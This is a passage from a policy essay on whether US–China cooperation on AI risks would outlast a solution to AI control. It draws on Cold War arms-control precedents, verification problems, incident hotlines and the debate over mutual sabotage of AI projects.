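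That limit may be hard to apply. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety techniques also make models more capable. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Publishing a better version of such a technique could make Chinese models both safer and more competitive. Even if alignment gives no lasting advantage, as the think tank claims, a particular method may still be unsafe to share.

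Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in joint safety work. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or let the rival cause harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They then compare four areas of work:

- Verification, or checking claims about AI systems and the computers that run them, is among the easier areas. Methods can be limited to confirming what both sides already know, as the Open Skies Treaty limited observation flights to certified sensors. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security, and a rival might build in a way to fake compliance, which open development would help to expose.
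- Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also among the easier areas because they mostly write down what both sides know. But governments and companies can bend standards to their own advantage.
- Shared infrastructure is harder. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train dangerous models.
- Joint evaluations are harder too, because the techniques that bring out a model's full abilities may also improve it. Tests of cyberattack skills could reveal national secrets, while tests for false or biased content usually would not.

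Only some of these areas depend on fear of runaway AI. Alignment research would be less needed once alignment was solved, but verification would become more useful, because even if both countries could control their AI, each would still need to know whether the other was keeping its promises. In the repeated game, better verification raises d and so makes restraint easier to sustain. Governments that want cooperation to continue after the control problem is solved therefore have a reason to start on verification now, while fear of uncontrolled AI still gives them an occasion to work together.

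Helping a rival to control its weapons need not end cooperation. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. They made Soviet weapons more controllable, and the two countries went on to negotiate arms control treaties for decades. But both countries still had reason to fear a nuclear war. Also, a better alignment method might make an AI model more powerful, whereas a permissive action link did not make a bomb more powerful.

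Countries can also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself, but when the rewards of winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. The model still assumes that the technology imposes risks on others, but the shared discoveries benefit the country that is behind whether or not it fears those risks. A pact would need a benefit like this if fear of runaway systems faded.

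### Two official attempts to separate danger from rivalry

Both governments have tried to separate some subjects from their competition. If they succeeded, cooperation on those subjects might continue even if AI became controllable.

The Chinese attempt came in the post of 30 August 2026, before the September talks, by Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the post called for all the parties to draw a clear distinction together between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition". A joint distinction is reasonable, since neither country would accept one drawn by the other. But the post also treated even the way Americans talk about the danger as part of the rivalry, describing the "control" that Washington proposed as an attempt to make China accept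 an order partly defined by American companies.

Mythos shows how hard it would be to separate security threats from competition. According to unnamed people cited by Bloomberg, Chinese officials worried both that someone could use the model as a weapon against China and that Anthropic was denying China access to it for normal purposes. The first concern sounds like a security threat and the second like competition, but both are about the same model. Today the two governments could at least classify an agent that has escaped everyone's control as a security threat. If every system obeyed its owner, they would lose their clearest example, and many of the remaining threats would come from a competitor's deliberate choices.

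On 20 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding, under which no major military operation should start without human involvement, had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These positions may be consistent, because two countries can compete to build better weapons and still agree on who must decide to use them. Ten days earlier, he had told a New York audience that the two nations could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", the newspaper also reported.

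His line has an advantage over the Chinese one because it names something both armed forces are supposed to refrain from doing, so the two sides can follow it without agreeing on what counts as a security threat. It also concerns delegation, which would remain a problem even after engineers had solved the problem of runaway AI. In principle, then, the Shenzhen understanding should last even if AI became controllable.

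The promise to wait for a human decision could become harder to keep if AI became controllable, though. Few generals today would want to let an unreliable machine start a major operation, so they give up little by making the promise. A machine that reliably carried out its orders would be more tempting, especially if it could act before enemy officers had time to respond. Each side would then have to ask whether the other was still keeping the promise, and military competition would put pressure on a rule that Bessent had tried to keep separate from competition.

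## Dangers that rivals with controllable AI would still share

The argument that cooperation would end depends on its third step, the claim that no remaining danger would give the two countries an equal reason to cooperate. Nuclear weapons are a good test of this claim. There was no risk that they would develop aims of their own, yet Washington and Moscow negotiated over them for decades. Both governments wanted to keep the weapons from other countries, avoid a war by mistake, and slow an arms race that was expensive and could make a first strike tempting.

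Rivals with perfectly obedient AI would have similar worries. Each would also fear domination by the other, but this is a different kind of problem because the outcome one side dreads is the other's victory.

### Dangerous tools in other hands

Even if every AI model did what its user asked, AI would make it easier for a gang to empty bank accounts or a sect to start an epidemic. Banks in both countries would be targets, and an epidemic that began in either could reach the other within days. Neither government could prevent this alone. Washington can forbid American companies to publish a dangerous model, but that achieves little if a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one, and Beijing has the same problem with American companies.

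The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union were arming against each other when they presented identical drafts in August 1967. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Other members agreed not to acquire any and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

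The superpowers did this partly to protect their own position. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that they used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Both feared that such challenges could upset the two-power order and make war between them more likely. Moscow, for example, badly wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower monopoly, and joined it only in 1992. That history would make it awkward for Beijing to decide with Washington which countries may have powerful AI. AI Safety in China summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who insists that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. She supports cooperation against cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud, but does not want AI security to become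 "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models and cloud services. A joint effort against criminals and terrorists would meet her conditions more easily than one against other governments.

An AI agreement would also have to work differently from the nuclear treaty. Nuclear inspectors mostly keep track of uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce, whereas anyone can copy a published model. The two governments would therefore have to act before release, by testing whether a model helps with attacks and protecting dangerous models from theft. Singer wants them to exchange methods of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but not the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into some models, or the prompts that draw out sensitive data. He adds that some of the most useful protections, such as better physical security at biological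 laboratories, would be needed worldwide.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries without nuclear weapons made the main sacrifice. A rule against publishing dangerous AI models would instead burden China more than the United States, because leading Chinese companies rely more on open-weight releases, so Beijing would probably want something in return.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how such promises can fail. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The convention did not provide for inspections, which might have exposed the programme.

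The nuclear treaty let Moscow keep its own weapons while denying them to others, but the convention required it to give up a weapon it thought it could control. For AI, this suggests that governments would find it much easier to keep hacking tools and virus designs from criminals than to give up developing such tools themselves.

NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that this prolongs agreements at the expense of US security. Washington did question Moscow in 1980 about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. But it could not prove its suspicions without access to the site, and it stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI promise that nobody could check would put Washington in the same position.

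### A war by mistake

Even with weapons they fully control, the United States and China could still fight a war that neither wanted and both would lose from. In November 1979, American computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack after someone loaded a training program by mistake. Officers checked their radars and satellites, saw no missiles and stood down. Missiles on both sides would have launched as ordered, and the danger was that a person might give that order by mistake.

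AI could leave officers with less time for such checks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that a race would speed up the automation of warfare. As a precedent for automating a nuclear launch, it cites the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was meant to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. It suggests that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. An obedient system can also act on false data an enemy has fed it. If hackers have secretly got into one country's systems, that country may enter a confrontation without knowing how vulnerable it is, so that both sides expect to win.

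The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow, as Lawfare recounts. It carried typed messages, which are harder to misunderstand than a conversation through interpreters.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 covered behaviour as well as communication. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The agreement barred captains from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and from shining searchlights at their bridges. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, so both countries could make their sailors safer without giving up military strength.

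A US–China agreement on AI could require each country to keep its agents out of the other's hospitals and nuclear command networks, with engineers meeting every year to review incidents. Controllable AI would make this easier, because a government could comply by giving its agents an order. It can't honestly promise where its agents will go if it doesn't control them.

More obedient AI could also make a real accident harder to believe. Suppose a government finds ten foreign AI agents in its important networks over several years, nine there by accident and one on orders. It can assume a 90% chance that any agent it finds is there by accident, so it may well wait for an explanation. Now suppose better control prevents eight of the accidents, leaving one in which a careless operator entered the wrong target. The government finds only two agents, but the chance that each is there by accident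 is now 50%.

If this government retaliates whenever it thinks an accident is less than 60% likely, it would not have retaliated against any of the original ten agents. It would now retaliate against both agents, even though one was released by accident. These numbers are invented, but they show how the danger of war could rise even as accidents became much rarer. The incident channel would then matter more, although its messages would be harder to believe.

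Control would at least let the responsible government stop the agent at once and hand over a record of its orders. A deliberate attacker could do this too, with a forged record, so it would be weak evidence of innocence, but stopping the agent would limit the damage. It would also remain plausible that somebody had stolen the model or that an officer had acted without permission.

Disputes over intention are common even with machines that people fully control. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. Each government blamed the other's pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days.

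The American ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials after that collision. A hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998, and the two defence ministries got their own in 2008, but neither solved the problem. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that calls had rung in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

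*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a dedicated line to address weaknesses in the speed, expertise, protocols and resilience of existing ones. The new line would help technical staff reach each other, but it would be no use if officials chose not to answer. Some Chinese strategists have argued that safety arrangements encourage American forces to operate closer to China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

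Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They conclude that Washington and Beijing can keep such dialogues going if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But Beijing suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. This record supports holding routine exchanges between specialists more than relying on a call in a crisis.

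Beijing may have more reason to answer a call about AI than one about an encounter at sea. American warships sail near China's coast far more often than Chinese warships approach the United States, so Beijing can see rules for these encounters as rules for how the United States may watch China. AI dangers expose power grids and hospitals in both countries.

### A race that invites attack

A race costs money even if it never leads to war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output. If two rivals both cut back, they could keep the same balance of power for less money. An AI race can also make both countries less safe, which Cai describes as a paradox because each side is seeking security through a technological advantage.

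In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to deal with both the cost and the insecurity of their arms race. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers for five years. They also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country only two small missile defence sites, later reduced to one. They limited defences to keep both sides vulnerable to retaliation, so that neither had reason to attack. If one country could shoot down the few rival missiles that survived its first strike, it might be tempted to strike, and its rival would want more missiles to overwhelm the defence.

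*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three purposes, disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that the Nixon administration combined them when it negotiated the ABM Treaty. An agreement can reduce a shared danger even if each government also hopes to gain from it, so American officials who want both AI talks and a lasting American lead are not necessarily being inconsistent.

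The 1972 limits froze missile launchers but not warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on fitting several warheads to each missile. A limit on AI data centres might similarly push developers to get more from the same computers.

The AI race could bring back the fear of a first strike, this time against computers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The premise, as Wildeford summarises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage even over nuclear-armed adversaries.

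Sabotage would remain a danger even if the control problem were solved. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival keeps control of it. Sabotage could start with a cyberattack and end with missiles aimed at data centres.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival finishes its AI project, so it needs to know how far the rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that it could find this out. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss an important new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025, partly because its Chinese developers had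 needed much less computing power than the officials expected.

Uncertainty alone could lead to an attack. Suppose a government rates the harm of being dominated at 20 and the harm of a limited war at 5, and thinks that a strike on its rival's data centre would certainly stop the project there. It does better to strike once it sees more than a 25% chance that the rival is about to win, even if there is a nearly 75% chance that the data centre is harmless. The rival, expecting this, may decide to strike first. AI Frontiers describes the same spiral and adds that the spying needed to watch a rival's progress could also help a country copy it.

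Other critics think MAIM is unstable. The forum post *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that it never reaches an equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy, and that it makes miscalculation more likely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) regard deterrence as promising because it would slow both countries, but they doubt it could stop AI progress permanently. They point out that if developers learned to protect their projects from hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would be dangerously unstable.

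Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while its rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, rivals will be inclined to sabotage each other whether or not anyone approves, and governments should try to make that situation more stable. This is a fair answer to critics who object to sabotage itself, but it doesn't help a government tell whether its rival is building a cloud service or seeking domination.

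The critics' objections are a reason to cooperate. In the example above, a government that could confirm that a data centre served ordinary customers would lower its estimate below 25% and leave it alone. The data centre's owner would benefit as much as the country watching it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose better communication, ways to verify what AI projects are doing, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Building them there could also make an attack easier to order.

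A closer equivalent to the ABM Treaty would be a promise not to use AI to undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports fears that superintelligence might find hidden submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Even if he is right, the fear alone could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Such a promise would be hard to verify, since submarine-hunting software could run on almost any large group of computers.

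Such agreements do not last forever either. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Both countries still controlled their weapons and could still have saved money by limiting them. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, says that we have to ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. China has refused to join the United States and Russia in nuclear limits, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, and it could make the same argument about AI for as long as it is behind.

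### Domination by the winner

Both countries fear domination, but it is not a shared danger by the definition used so far, because each fears a different outcome. Washington would dread a world in which China's controllable superintelligence decided every dispute, while Beijing might welcome it. The danger also comes from one rival winning, rather than from something outside the rivalry, such as a terrorist or a faulty warning system.

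Even if AI is controllable, the US and China can still reach a bargain if both would rather have no winner than gamble on winning. For example, if winning is worth 5, losing is worth −20, and having no winner is worth 0, racing at even odds has an expected value of −7.5, so both prefer an agreement that neither will win. With the same values, a country that puts its chances above 80% prefers to race. A bargain is most likely when both think they could lose, and a clear American lead, or Chinese confidence about catching up, would make it harder. The agreement would also need inspections, because each country would still prefer winning to having no winner.

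Katzke and Futerman think a bargain should be easier than this. If superintelligence would be militarily decisive, as advocates of an American race to build it believe, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. They cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war with the leading country.

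They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but there would be no Chinese project to race against in that case. Washington might keep its own project secret, but the project's size would make that very difficult. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but this would require a race so close that the United States had no lead to use for safety work. Spying creates a similar dilemma, because China can keep up if it steals the research, and has more reason to attack if it can't.

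The risk of a preventive war can discourage racing just as the risk of a runaway system can. If the catastrophe in the earlier example is such a war, racing alone still stops being worthwhile once war is more than 8% likely. Two rivals with perfectly controllable AI could therefore still be in a stag hunt. But restraint would then depend on each being able to hurt the other. If the United States could make its data centres invulnerable, it would have much less to fear from racing.

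Two entries in Katzke and Futerman's payoff table appear to be swapped, because as printed the table makes restraint the best choice whatever the other side does. If the entries are switched to match their text, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. A country would then choose restraint if it were only about 11% confident that its rival would too. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect, which follows from their assumption that mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as mutual racing. The payoffs in the earlier worked example required much higher confidence.

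The argument also relies partly on the risk of losing control of AI, so solving that problem would weaken the argument. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. A state that cares only about its survival would build it. If engineers reduced the risk of losing control to zero, that state would build it with even less hesitation.

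The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that the company, project leader or security agency in charge of an obedient superintelligence would have power over its own country as well as foreign rivals, and might use it to stage a coup. They worry about American democracy, but the Communist Party would have as much reason to fear a general or an executive with such a system. Each government could guard against this alone, so it is a parallel problem more than a shared one. A race would still make it worse for both by encouraging speed and secrecy.

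Rivals can agree to give up a type of weapon without settling which of them will lead the world. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all its land-based intermediate-range missiles, which both it and the United States could do without. Some sceptics think that such hostile rivals cannot make a meaningful bargain. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its opponents want to overturn it, but the Soviet Union also wanted to change that order when it made the 1987 agreement.

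### Why a common interest is often not enough

Coe and Vaynman ask why arms control is so rare when almost any arms race wastes money on both sides. They argue that inspectors with enough access could catch cheating but might also learn where a country is weak, so fear of cheating alone doesn't explain the rarity. An agreement has to be transparent enough to reveal cheating and private enough that the inspecting side can't exploit what it sees. If no level of access meets both conditions, the governments can't reach a deal even if both want one.

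How much access inspectors need depends on how quickly cheating could pay off. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to the country that might cheat, and it loses this if its rival finds out. A secret weapons programme costs 0.4 to try and is worth 10 if it succeeds, at which point the rival finds out anyway. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, leaving aside the lower value of later gains, cheating does not pay if:

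4 × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ 10λ − 0.4

Here λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. If λ is 20%, inspectors need to detect at least 25% of such programmes, and if λ rises to 30%, they need to detect 50%. AI that speeds up research, including research on AI, would probably raise λ and so require more intrusive inspections.

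The historical cases fit this explanation fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and Britain refused inspections that would have revealed how poorly armed it was. A proposed nuclear freeze failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded a few years later because by then each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, without inspectors.

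A treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles moved on trucks. The United States first proposed letting inspectors visit any site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

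Iraq is the most worrying case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he obstructed inspections that might have helped the United States overthrow him. Washington took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003. A government that closed its AI laboratories to protect ordinary military secrets could raise the same suspicion.

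Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships with a similar effect, because they are small and hard to tell from civilian technology. The same is true of much of AI. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but argue that a superintelligence project would stand out, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that governments could keep separate from military computers. Their argument is less convincing now that companies sell their most capable models to the public, because the same data centre may train a chatbot and a military planning system. Katzke and Futerman also admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make the project harder to find.

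A trusted third party could inspect a site and report only whether its owner was complying. AI might eventually do this job, but a controllable AI follows someone's instructions. Neither government would allow an AI inspector into its data centres if the other controlled it, so they would have to build one together that neither could control.

### What missiles had that AI lacks

Cold War negotiators could compare arsenals by counting missile silos, but AI capability has no comparable unit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls existing assessments of it imprecise and often wrong, so rivals may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. That is a bigger problem for an agreement to slow the race than for rules about behaviour, because the victim of an intrusion can complain that an AI agent broke into a hospital without knowing how capable the agent was.

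The threat of mutual destruction also made a lead less important. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but once enough Soviet missiles could survive an attack, extra American warheads could not make a nuclear war worth fighting. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would change little. An AI agreement might leave no room for small violations if a small secret lead could grow into a decisive one.

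Much therefore depends on whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right that it couldn't, the loser of an AI race could still destroy the winner's cities, and both governments could come to see a lead in AI as they came to see extra warheads, which were expensive and alarming but not decisive. But if AI could defeat deterrence, the first country to discover this might have little reason to tell the other.
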